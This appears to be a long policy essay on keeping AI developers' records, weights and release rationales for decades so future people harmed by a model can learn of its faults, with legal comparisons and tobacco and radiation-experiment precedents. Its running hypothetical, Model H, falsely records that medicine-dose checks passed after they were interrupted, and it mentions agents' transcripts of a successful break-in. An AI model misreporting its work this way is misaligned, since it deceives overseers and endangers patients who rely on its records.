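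Preserving weights matters most for closed models, because the developer may hold the only copies. Copies of an open-weight model will probably survive somewhere, but they may have been altered. The developer should keep the original and publish its hash so that others can recognise it. The developer should also keep any version it tested but never released.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it used significantly within the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. That could easily cover the 39 years until the woman's injury, unlike a fixed period of five or ten years. But the commitment is voluntary, and a bankruptcy like those of the two Swiss companies could end it. Weights also don't show why a company released a model, so the woman would still need the rest of the records.

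Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping it secure is harder, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Encryption helps, but if somebody loses the key, the model is lost too. The developer could split the key mathematically among five organisations so that any three, but no fewer, can rebuild it. The archive would then remain accessible if two of them were lost, and no employee could open it alone.

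### A summary file for the woman's model

Most people who needed to know about the fault would never open the full archive. For them, a short file could describe the fault and list where to find more information. For the model in the example, the file might read as follows.

> Summary file for Model H, written on 20 May 2026. Staff must review it every five years and whenever they learn something new about the fault. Model H is a general-purpose language model. The developer published its weights on 14 May 2026 and cannot recall them, and anyone may have copied or changed them. In a simulated hospital ward, the model had to check each dose before it ordered a medicine. In 9 of 400 runs, a software error interrupted the check and the model wrote that the dose had passed. The developer released this same version. Staff do not know the cause and did not look for the same fault in other kinds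 of work. If your system descends from Model H, or if someone trained it on Model H's output, its own record of a check is not reliable. You can test for the fault by interrupting a check on purpose and seeing what the system writes. The release committee accepted the risk because it expected a pharmacist to review every order. If nobody does this where you work, its reasoning does not apply to you. Two engineers asked for a three-month delay. The committee also rejected a plan to keep the model on the developer's servers, mainly because a competitor was about to release a similar model. The system card mentions "rare errors in long tasks" but not the false records. Two outside archives hold the transcripts, prompts, scoring rules, incident log, safety argument, committee minutes and original weights. Their addresses and the hash of the archive are on the next page. Staff destroyed the details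 of three tests concerning biological weapons, but the archive lists what those tests covered and explains the decision.

The advice to interrupt a check would probably be the most useful part in 2065, since a hospital engineer could follow it without opening the archive. She could tell from the sentence about the pharmacist when the committee's reasoning had stopped applying. The company's lawyers would probably want to remove the sentences about the competitor and the system card, so a rule about the file's required contents would have to cover the reasons for the release as well as the fault.

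Someone would have to keep the file up to date. If staff discovered the cause in 2027, the file's statement that they don't know it would become misleading. The old version should stay in the archive, though, because it shows what the company knew when it released the model.

### What the law requires

Existing and proposed laws cover some of these records. Under Article 18 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must keep its technical documentation and some related records for ten years after the system goes on the market. A general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system in itself, but a medical system built on one may be. Article 18 also requires each member state to decide how its authorities will get the documents if the provider goes bankrupt. Anthropic's commitment leaves that problem open.

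The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to document their evaluations and safeguards and to keep those documents for ten years after release. They also agree to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years and to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments. Tracking those decisions comes fairly close to keeping a decision rationale, though the code doesn't specifically require developers to record dissent.

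California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer to publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could threaten security. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* explains that they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement applies only to what they cut from the published documents, so it would not cover transcripts that never appeared in a draft of either document.

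New York started with a more ambitious plan. An early print of the State Senate's RAISE bill, S. 6953-A, required a large developer to keep its safety protocol, including every revision, for as long as a frontier model was in use plus five years. It set a similar period for audit reports and test results, which had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If a company sold all its rights in a model, the buyer would have taken over its duties, but this wouldn't have helped if the company closed without a buyer.

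Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Those amendments probably removed the longer retention period. Gluck describes the two laws' rules on safety frameworks as largely identical, and her comparison of their requirements lists no New York rule requiring retention for the length of deployment plus five years. If Gluck is right, New York dropped the provision that would have helped the woman most.

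The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still a bill, would set three retention periods. A large developer would have to keep each annual audit report for as long as one of its frontier models was in use, plus five years. It would have to keep anything it redacted from a public document for at least five years after publication. The largest developers would also have to hire independent organisations to assess their safety measures, and both developer and assessor would have to keep the full assessment and its supporting materials for at least five years. Those materials might include transcripts, but only if the assessors had relied on them.

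The table applies each rule to a model that a company releases in 2026 and withdraws in 2028. It assumes that any audit or assessment also takes place in 2026.

| Law or text | What the developer keeps | For how long | Who may see it | The duty ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation and related records for high-risk systems | 10 years from release | National authorities | 2036 |
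| EU code of practice | Documents on the model, its evaluations and safeguards | 10 years from release | The EU's AI Office | 2036 |
| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | No general right of access | 2031 |
| RAISE, early print | Safety protocol, test records and audit reports | Deployment plus 5 years | State officials, for the protocol and audit reports | 2033 |
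| FRONTIER Act, audits | Full audit report | Deployment plus 5 years | Commerce Department; others see a redacted copy | 2033 |
| FRONTIER Act, redactions | Information redacted from published documents | At least 5 years | Commerce Department | 2031 |
| FRONTIER Act, assessments | Full assessment and supporting materials | At least 5 years | Commerce Department and Attorney General | 2031 |

In every row, the duty to keep records ends before the woman is born in 2040. A company could delete all these records on schedule without breaking any of the rules. The deletion would also happen before she was conceived, so the non-identity problem would make it harder for her to complain about it. Extending a five-year period to ten wouldn't change this. A fixed period would have to last at least 39 years to reach 2065, and she would need the records before then to avoid the injury.

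A period that depends on how long people use the model makes more sense, because it roughly follows the danger. If the model stayed in use until 2060, a deployment-plus-five-years rule would run until 2065. But it isn't clear when deployment of an open-weight model ends. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to others to use, modify or copy. If the developer removed its download page in 2028, it could argue that it no longer makes the model available. The woman could answer that people can still copy it only because the developer released it. A better rule would explicitly extend the period for as long as people are known to be using the model or its descendants, with a minimum of several decades because nobody can find all the copies.

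The wording of the FRONTIER Act might accidentally help future generations. The developer must keep an audit report while "a frontier model of such developer" is in use. Read literally, that could mean any of its frontier models. A successful company might therefore have to keep a 2026 report until five years after it stopped offering frontier models. A court might prefer the narrower reading, and even the broader one would cover only the auditor's report, not the test results behind it.

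Enforcement of the bill's other record-keeping rule also looks weak. The section on independent assessments lists the subsections whose violation can lead to a fine of up to $1 million a day, but omits the one on keeping records. This may be a drafting error, because the list includes a subsection about state attorneys general that imposes no duties on developers. The Attorney General could perhaps still ask a court to order compliance.

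The woman could not expect to get the government's copy either, because the FRONTIER Act exempts assessment reports and supporting materials that the Commerce Department receives from the Freedom of Information Act and sets no end date for the exemption. The public would have the redacted version, which might leave out the false checks.

Rules for reporting incidents don't fill the gap, because the reports they require can be short. California's law requires a developer to give the date of a critical incident, explain why it qualifies, say whether it involved internal use of the model and add, in the words of Gluck's comparison, "a short and plain statement". By contrast, METR needed about 1,300 transcripts to explain one incident.

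### A federal bill that may still change

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July and that it had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The Democrats then won control of both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models.

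The rewrite could also affect how long developers must keep records under state law. Trahan's office had said that the original bill would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) with federal rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her 19 November outline would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. A state would then have a better chance of being allowed to require developers to keep records for 40 years. Trahan had not published the full text by 29 November, so the retention periods in the July version may change.

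### Other people's conversations

Keeping everything for 40 years would solve many of these problems, but some of the records are about people who never agreed to have them kept. This led to a dispute in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The newspaper wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

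OpenAI normally removed a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it, so the order made it keep conversations that people believed would soon disappear. The order covered ordinary users but not business customers on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI objected that complying would break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld the order. The duty to save new conversations ended that September, although OpenAI had to keep the ones it had already saved for the case.

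Both sides had a reasonable point. The newspaper couldn't prove what ChatGPT had written if the logs no longer existed, and the woman would have the same problem if the developer's records were gone. But users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and most of those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order was controversial even though it lasted only a few months. Under a 40-year rule, a man who asked about a sexually transmitted infection at 20 would still have to worry at 60 about who might read the conversation. Removing his name might not be enough to hide his identity, since people often mention their job, town or relatives.

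European data protection law generally forbids organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, but makes an exception for public-interest archives that have safeguards. It is doubtful whether a company's own store of old chats would qualify.

Most of the records the woman needs don't involve customers. The 400 hospital runs used invented patients. The safety argument and the committee's minutes concern the company's own decisions. The Hugging Face transcripts came from agents taking a test, so keeping them doesn't have to expose anyone's ChatGPT conversations. The transcripts would still need protection, because they describe a successful break-in and may contain other companies' confidential information.

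The incident log is harder to keep because the clinic that complained in 2027 might have sent the developer a real patient's notes, and the fault might depend on something in them. The developer could write a new prompt with an invented patient, confirm that it produces the same false check, and delete the original after a few years. Before the deletion, an outside auditor could compare the two and sign a statement that the new version is faithful. Later readers would have to trust the auditor, which is worse than being able to check the original but much better than having no record of the complaint.

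For ordinary chats in which nothing went wrong, a developer could keep counts and delete the text. The woman may need to know how many people used the model for medical work in 2027 and how often they reported a false check, but she doesn't need to read her mother's chats from that year.

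## Can records opened later replace disclosure now?

Suppose the developer of Model H pays two outside archives to keep the transcripts, the committee's minutes and the original weights, and announces that anyone may read them from 2066. Whenever someone asks in 2026 about the model's faults, the company replies that it has nothing to hide because everything will eventually be public.

A critic could fairly object that the company is claiming to be candid while telling nobody anything. Everyone who could prevent the woman's injury has to act before 2065, including the engineers who build on the model in 2026 and the hospital managers who in 2048 stop paying pharmacists to check orders. None of them can read the archive. The managers who approved the release will probably have retired or died before it opens, so they risk very little by making the promise. The promise may even do harm, because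 a regulator who believes the evidence is safely stored may press less hard to see it now.

The company could answer that early and late disclosure are for different readers. Nobody can yet tell which of the 391 uneventful test runs will help explain the fault, and few people will want to read them until the fault has hurt someone. Some records, such as the objections of the two engineers who asked for a delay, might also do damage if released too soon, but by 2056 both engineers may well have retired.

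This is a good reason to seal the minutes for thirty years, but not to withhold the fault itself. Withholding the fault makes nobody safer, and a hospital engineer who learned that the model sometimes records checks it never made could test for the problem that afternoon.

The opening date affects whether the records can protect the woman. If the company publishes its summary file in 2026, a manager who plans to drop the pharmacists in 2048 can find out that the release committee was relying on them. If the only copy is in an archive that opens in 2056, somebody might discover the problem eight years after the pharmacists left and nine years before the injury, but only if they thought to look. An archive that opens in 2066 can help her hold the company to account, but it can't prevent the injury. The company therefore needs a separate reason for sealing each document, and a promise to publish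 it one day isn't a reason.

### What the tobacco files achieved

In 1963 Addison Yeaman, a lawyer and senior executive at the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, which he called an addictive drug. The public found out in 1994, after a whistleblower copied a few thousand pages of the company's documents. According to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation documents*, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received one set from a sender using the name "Mr. Butts". Brown & Williamson sued to remove the papers from the university's library and lost.

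The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1988 that nicotine was addictive, so when the memo became public in 1994, people learned more from it about the company than about cigarettes. If it had been published in 1963, smokers could have known about the addiction 25 years before the Surgeon General's conclusion.

Lawsuits then made far more documents public. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies required them to place their documents from the case in two public depositories, and a national settlement that year required them to publish documents online as well. *Open doorway to truth* puts the total at about 70 million pages. The federal government sued in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She ordered them to keep publishing documents from smoking lawsuits until September 2021.

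The tobacco industry's files became public too late for people who had already died from smoking, which was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year by the early 1990s. Some living smokers and some families of dead smokers used the files in court. Michael Cummings, a professor who has testified in more than 100 trials, says in The Royal Gazette's *The archive that exposed Big Tobacco* that smokers win about 75 percent of them. That figure covers only people whose cases were strong enough to reach trial.

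The files also helped people who had never smoked. According to The Royal Gazette, they strengthened the national settlement, which ended most cigarette advertising. A child born in 1998 grew up with a little more protection, partly because of memos that executives had written before she was born. Late disclosure could help her because the companies were still selling cigarettes. The woman born in 2040 could benefit in the same way if the archive opened before she was hurt and while people were still using Model H's descendants.

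But the companies never meant these files for future generations. In 1998 their lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to keep the Minnesota documents secret, arguing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco's Files Opened for Trial Use*, that releasing them would irreparably harm the industry's defence in hundreds of other cases. Companies outside the settlements had no duty to publish their files. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China* notes that Japan Tobacco, which was not part of the national settlement, was under no pressure to be transparent. *Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) relied on 24 leaked documents to examine how Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate handled science between 2012 and 2020.

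Even the tobacco companies under court order kept many documents from the public. By February 2014 they had produced about 328,000 documents dated from 2004 to 2013, but had marked 61 percent of them as privileged or confidential. The companies also destroyed documents, and *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a history of the industry's joint lobbying bodies, calls its own account conservative for that reason.

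### The plutonium patients

In the 1940s, doctors working with the American atomic bomb programme secretly injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to see how it behaved in the body. When one of the patients, Elmer Allen, later said what had happened to him, people took it as a sign of paranoia. The Seattle Times' *Traced* (1993) reports that Allen and four other patients were all dead by the time a New Mexico newspaper identified them, after a search that had begun six years earlier.

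Officials kept the experiments secret for reasons beyond national security. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 memo from the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that took over the bomb programme. In it, the commission told staff not to release any document about experiments with humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

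In 1994 President Clinton appointed a committee to investigate government-sponsored radiation experiments on people. The committee reported the following year that there had been several thousand of them. It gathered more than a million pages of evidence and acknowledged that it could not have given this account if agencies had kept no records.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments also found large gaps in the records, which it describes in *The Records of Our Past*, a chapter of its report. In 1973 CIA director Richard Helms ordered his staff to destroy most records of MKULTRA, a secret programme of experiments on people. The Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence files probably covered deliberate releases of radiation, but officials purged them in the 1970s and as late as 1989. The Department of Veterans Affairs had kept confidential files in case veterans sued over radiation,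 but could no longer work out exactly what had been in them.

The committee assumed that most of these losses were routine, but it often couldn't check because agencies had also lost the records of what they had destroyed. It therefore recommended that agencies keep every notice of destruction permanently. The Clinton administration rejected this as impractical in the Department of Energy's *Openness in Government*, though the president did direct agencies to keep all records of classified experiments on people. A single AI developer could follow the committee's recommendation much more easily, since software could log the name, date and subject of every file that staff deleted.

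When the government apologised, Mary Jean Connell was the only known survivor of the plutonium and uranium injections. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. Apologizes To Victims Of Radiation Experiments* reports that scientists injected her with uranium in 1946, when she was 24 and in hospital for an eating disorder. She learned about it nearly fifty years later. At 74, she received $400,000 and an apology from the energy secretary.

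The committee thought the government should compensate people if it had hidden the experiments from them to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. It counted 70 such people. According to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the government knew the names of only 18 of them, so the other 52, or their families, could receive nothing unless somebody found out who they were.

The disclosure was useless as a warning. The committee found no one in the biomedical experiments whose health a notification could still protect. Connell got an answer and some money from the disclosure, but she could not get an apology from anyone responsible. In the speech that the Department of Energy reprints, Clinton said that the leaders who had made the decisions were "no longer here to take responsibility for what they did".

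The delay harmed uranium miners much more. The government studied their health while they worked in levels of radon, a radioactive gas, that it knew were hazardous. It failed to warn them adequately, although the committee thought a warning would probably not have threatened national security. At least several hundred miners died of lung cancer, and opening records later could not replace a warning while they were still working in the mines.

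### Writing less down

Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to open their files, but fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason not to create or keep such files. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being sued, and a memo would add $50 million to the damages it would then pay. Keeping the memo costs it $5 million on average. If the fine for deleting the memo is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is one in two, deletion costs $500,000 on average. With these invented figures, a company that cared only about money would delete the memo.

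British American Tobacco's Australian business adopted a "Document Retention Policy" in 1985. *McCabe v. British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited*, a summary in Tobacco Control Laws' database of tobacco cases, reports that the trial judge, Justice Eames, found that the policy anticipated lawsuits. The plaintiff, Rolah McCabe, had lung cancer. In March 2002 Eames found that the company had systematically destroyed relevant documents for about 15 years, making a fair trial impossible. He struck out its defence and gave judgment for McCabe.

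McCabe died that October. In December an appeal court reversed the decision. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* (2002), the judges agreed that the company had not met its duty to hand over documents, but did not agree that the harm to McCabe's case justified striking out the defence. Her family's case continued until a confidential settlement in 2011.

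The two courts disagreed about the company's motives, but nobody disputed the following dates. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, reports that the company faced at least one Australian lawsuit about smoking and disease at all times between November 1990 and March 1998. During those years it used "hold orders" to stop staff from destroying documents, and it revoked the last order in March 1998, when the last of those cases ended. A rule that protects records only during a lawsuit would not help the woman, because she can't sue over Model H until 2065 and perhaps nobody else will.

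The state of Victoria later passed civil and criminal laws on document destruction. The McCabe Centre's *The McCabe case* credits the lawsuit for these laws and says later evidence supports Eames's view of the policy. The centre isn't neutral, since it is named after McCabe and campaigns against tobacco.

Companies can also avoid creating records or delete them. Tobacco companies responded to the lawsuits partly by discouraging staff from exchanging information in writing. Google, which also trains frontier models, let many internal chats delete themselves after 24 hours, including chats it should have saved for lawsuits. In one of those lawsuits, brought by the games company Epic, a federal judge in California told the jury in 2023 that it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

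An instruction like that deters deletion more than a small fine does. If a court assumes a missing memo contained what the plaintiff says it did, the company gains little by destroying it. The European Commission proposed a similar rule for AI in its AI Liability Directive, but dropped the proposal in 2025. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the directive would have let courts order the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presume that the provider had breached its duty of care if it refused.

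The presumption works only if the court knows that a record should exist. Mandatory retention helps by specifying which records a company must keep. If the law requires minutes of every release decision, a company without them would have to explain why. But no law can require an engineer to put a private doubt in writing, and a company could comply by deciding informally and then holding an official meeting whose minutes reveal little.

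Limited legal protection might encourage people to write more. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an air crash out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI could stop anyone from suing the two engineers over what they wrote about Model H. But it shouldn't stop the woman from using their objections against the company, since those objections may be her best proof that the company knew about the fault.

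Kierans and colleagues draw on the Price-Anderson Act, an American law that caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. They suggest that a similar cap could reward AI developers for documenting their safety work thoroughly. They acknowledge that a cap would not limit the harm itself, so victims of a serious accident would not be fully compensated unless someone else paid the rest.

They also argue that good documentation protects responsible developers by helping them show that they took care. This is probably true of a company whose records mostly reflect well on it. But a company with a damning memo has the strongest motive to delete it, and the argument gives the company no reason to keep it.

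Depositing records with an outside archive works better against a company that would delete them. If the developer has to send its records to the archive within days of creating them, it gains nothing by deleting its own copy later. Its lawyers could still keep damaging records out of the archive by claiming they were confidential legal advice. Someone other than the company's lawyers should rule on such claims, and even a successful claim should only delay when the records are opened.

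When records are missing anyway, the law can at least require less proof from the victim. Uranium miners who claimed compensation had to prove how much radon they had been exposed to, although nobody had taken accurate measurements in many mines. The Clinton administration proposed letting them rely on how long they had worked underground instead. A law for AI could similarly let the woman prove that her hospital's system descended from Model H, without also having to prove what the developer's lost test results would have shown.

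### Secrets that expire and secrets that don't

A company can be justified in sealing test results that would be dangerous to publish, but it can give the same reason for hiding information that is merely embarrassing. The *ACHRE Report*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes how Atomic Energy Commission officials told the public that secrecy should be limited to national security, while privately citing public relations and lawsuits as reasons to keep information secret. As late as the early 1970s, officials reportedly gave bad publicity as a reason for hiding details of the plutonium injections.

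The radiation committee accepted that the government had needed some secrecy, but complained that officials seldom considered when the need would end. Shortly before the commission took over the atomic programme, a panel known as the Tolman Committee had advised that disclosure was in the country's long-run interest, by which it meant years, not decades. But information that started out secret often stayed secret. The radiation committee concluded that anyone who keeps a risk secret from the people exposed to it must make sure that a timely public accounting will be possible later.

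In 1995 Clinton ordered that most older records of permanent historical value become public automatically after five years, unless they fell under an exemption. Under that rule an agency needs a reason to keep such a record secret. But the order did not cover atomic energy information, so it left out much of the material that had concerned the committee.

AI secrets will also lapse at different speeds. A method for training models faster may be common knowledge within two years, and Sam McCandlish's worry that Anthropic's redacted details might help others go faster would then no longer apply to it. Other secrets can become more dangerous with time. Scientists published the genome of the smallpox virus in the early 1990s, when nobody could build a virus that large from its sequence. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had made horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered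 from a company.

A fixed opening date therefore suits training methods but not instructions for making a pathogen. The developer should have to say why it is sealing a document and propose an opening date, and the document should open on that date unless somebody other than the developer agrees to an extension. Instructions for a weapon should stay sealed until somebody decides they are safe to release, which may never happen.

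The developer understands the danger best, but it gains from secrecy, so it shouldn't make the final decision. A regulator advised by biologists and security specialists would be a better judge of most cases. But if the government used the same model in military or intelligence work, it would have a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. An independent panel or a court should then decide.

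Whoever decides what to seal, the public should be able to see a list of the sealed files, with a general reason for each. A reader of the list for Model H in 2030 could learn that the developer had sealed one file on biological weapons and 14 on "commercial matters", and ask why a dispute about pharmacists was among the 14.

### Who should hold the records?

The tobacco case shows what can happen when a company holds its own archive. In 2011 the companies asked a court for permission to close the Minnesota depository, which cost them $1 million a year. They argued that the same documents were available on their websites. Staff at the university library in San Francisco compared the catalogues and found more than 100,000 documents in the depository that were missing from the websites. The companies withdrew their request and put the missing documents online.

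The companies had also moved more than 3,000 documents from the public part of the depository to a locked room. After Judge Kessler made them explain each removal, more than 2,300 went back to the public part. The omissions may have been an honest mistake, but nobody could have found them by looking only at the companies' websites.

The table gives a rough judgment of how different custodians would compare for an archive that has to last until 2066.

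| Custodian | Independence from the developer | Ability to understand the records | Chance of lasting 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Very good until the staff leave | Uncertain |
| National archive | Good | Poor without outside help | Very good |
| University library | Good, unless the developer funds it | Fair | Good |
| AI regulator | Fair, since staff may move to and from the industry | Good | Uncertain, since a government can abolish it |
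| Representative of future generations | Good | Poor without technical staff | Poor so far |

A national archive with a fixed opening date is the best single choice for preserving records, and the fixed date prevents people whom the records might embarrass from deciding when to open them. But archivists may not notice that a test result lacks its scoring rule. An archive also cannot open records it never received. The radiation committee's researchers, for example, could not read the files that agencies had purged before any archivist saw them. A regulator could notice both problems because it would already know which tests the developer had run.

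It would make sense for the regulator to check the records when they arrive and for the archive to keep them. Schwarz (2022), in *Intergenerational justice starts now*, points out that any body made up of people can be corrupted or destroyed. He is writing about guardians for nuclear waste, but the same is true of archivists and regulators. A second copy in a university library, preferably in another country, would let somebody compare the catalogues, as the librarians in San Francisco did.

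### Can anyone speak for the unborn?

A few countries have appointed officials to represent future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 law. The commissioner can review how Welsh public bodies take account of the long term and make recommendations, but can't veto decisions. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to.

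In the office's best-known test, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued against a planned motorway around Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The First Minister cited the cost and the damage to the environment, so it is hard to know how much difference Howe made. The office has no authority over a private AI developer in California and cannot open a company's archive.

Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, whose head could demand information from government bodies and ask for time to examine bills. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, and it later abolished the post. Hungary appointed a separate parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008, but in 2012 the commissioner became a deputy to a general ombudsman. Both offices lasted less than a quarter of the time between Model H's release and the woman's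 injury.

An official whose post may not last shouldn't hold the only copy of the records, but could have special rights to read them. The official could request records on the woman's behalf in 2031, inspect the sealed files every five years, and apply to open one early if it described a danger that people could still avoid. If parliament then abolished the post, the records would still be in the archive.

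Representatives also have to guess what later people want, and people who agree that future generations should be considered may still disagree about what would be best for them. Schwarz surveyed 716 people with an interest in Germany's search for a nuclear waste site. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average agreement that the process must consider future generations was 8.31. But they gave almost equal support to two opposing views of what would be best for those generations, averaging 5.14 for keeping the repository open and 5.06 for sealing it at once. Schwarz recruited them partly through Facebook and political groups, so they don't represent Germans as a whole.

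Young people in Germany have founded a Council of the Young Generation to take part in the search, on the grounds that they will live to see the repository built. This may be the more practical model for AI. Someone who is 20 in 2026 will be 59 when the woman is hurt, and so has a personal interest in what the archive contains.

### When the developer is sold or closes

A company that buys an AI developer may take over its legal liabilities, and therefore the motive to delete its records. If the developer goes bankrupt instead, American law generally lets the trustee who winds it up abandon property that is a burden or has little value, which could easily include old test logs that need forty years of storage.

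Medical records get more protection. If a bankrupt American hospital can't afford to store its patients' files, the trustee must advertise for a year, try to contact the patients, and ask federal agencies to take whatever nobody has claimed. The trustee may destroy the files only after taking these steps. This is a sensible model for AI records, but an advertisement in 2030 can't reach someone born in 2040. The trustee should therefore have to offer the records to a national archive first, along with money that the developer set aside while it was solvent.

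A deposited record is useful only if someone can open it. The blood-testing company Theranos gave federal prosecutors an encrypted copy of its laboratory database in August 2018, as it was closing down, and then dismantled the original system. The prosecutors didn't have the key needed to open the copy, and they and the defence later blamed each other for the loss. An archive should open and read every deposit on the day it arrives, while the developer still has staff who can find the key.

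Brown & Williamson combined its American business with R. J. Reynolds in 2004 and no longer exists as a separate cigarette maker. A university library has the documents, so anyone can still read Yeaman's memo.
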